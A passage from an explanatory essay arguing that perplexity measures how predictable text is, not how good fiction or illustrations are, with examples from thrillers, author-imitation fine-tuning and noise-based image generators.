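A model with low perplexity on a novel is good at predicting the novelist's next word. Writing a novel is a different task, because there is no next word to predict until the writer chooses it. Novelists don't assign probabilities to words as they write, so there is no human perplexity score for writing that a model could match.

Better fiction might be harder to predict. A thriller made of familiar phrases gets a low perplexity because most of them appear in the model's training data, while a strange and brilliant sentence gets a high one. But text that is hard to predict isn't always good, since random words are the hardest to predict and nobody wants to read them. A publisher who ranked manuscripts by perplexity, in either direction, would therefore choose badly.

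The imitation experiments also suggest that a model's fiction can improve a great deal while its general ability to predict text hardly changes. The trained writers came to favor the model's imitations after it received extra training on one author's books. That training would help the model predict the author's prose, but there is little reason to expect it to help with the news reports, computer code and encyclopedia articles that a general test would probably include.

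Pictures are even further from what the measure was designed for. Many image generators produce a whole picture by gradually removing random noise, without predicting a next word. Researchers can calculate similar scores for images, but the scores depend heavily on small details such as the grain of the paper, because these take up far more of the data than what an art director looks at. If the girl's yellow coat turns green on page seven, the score may barely change.
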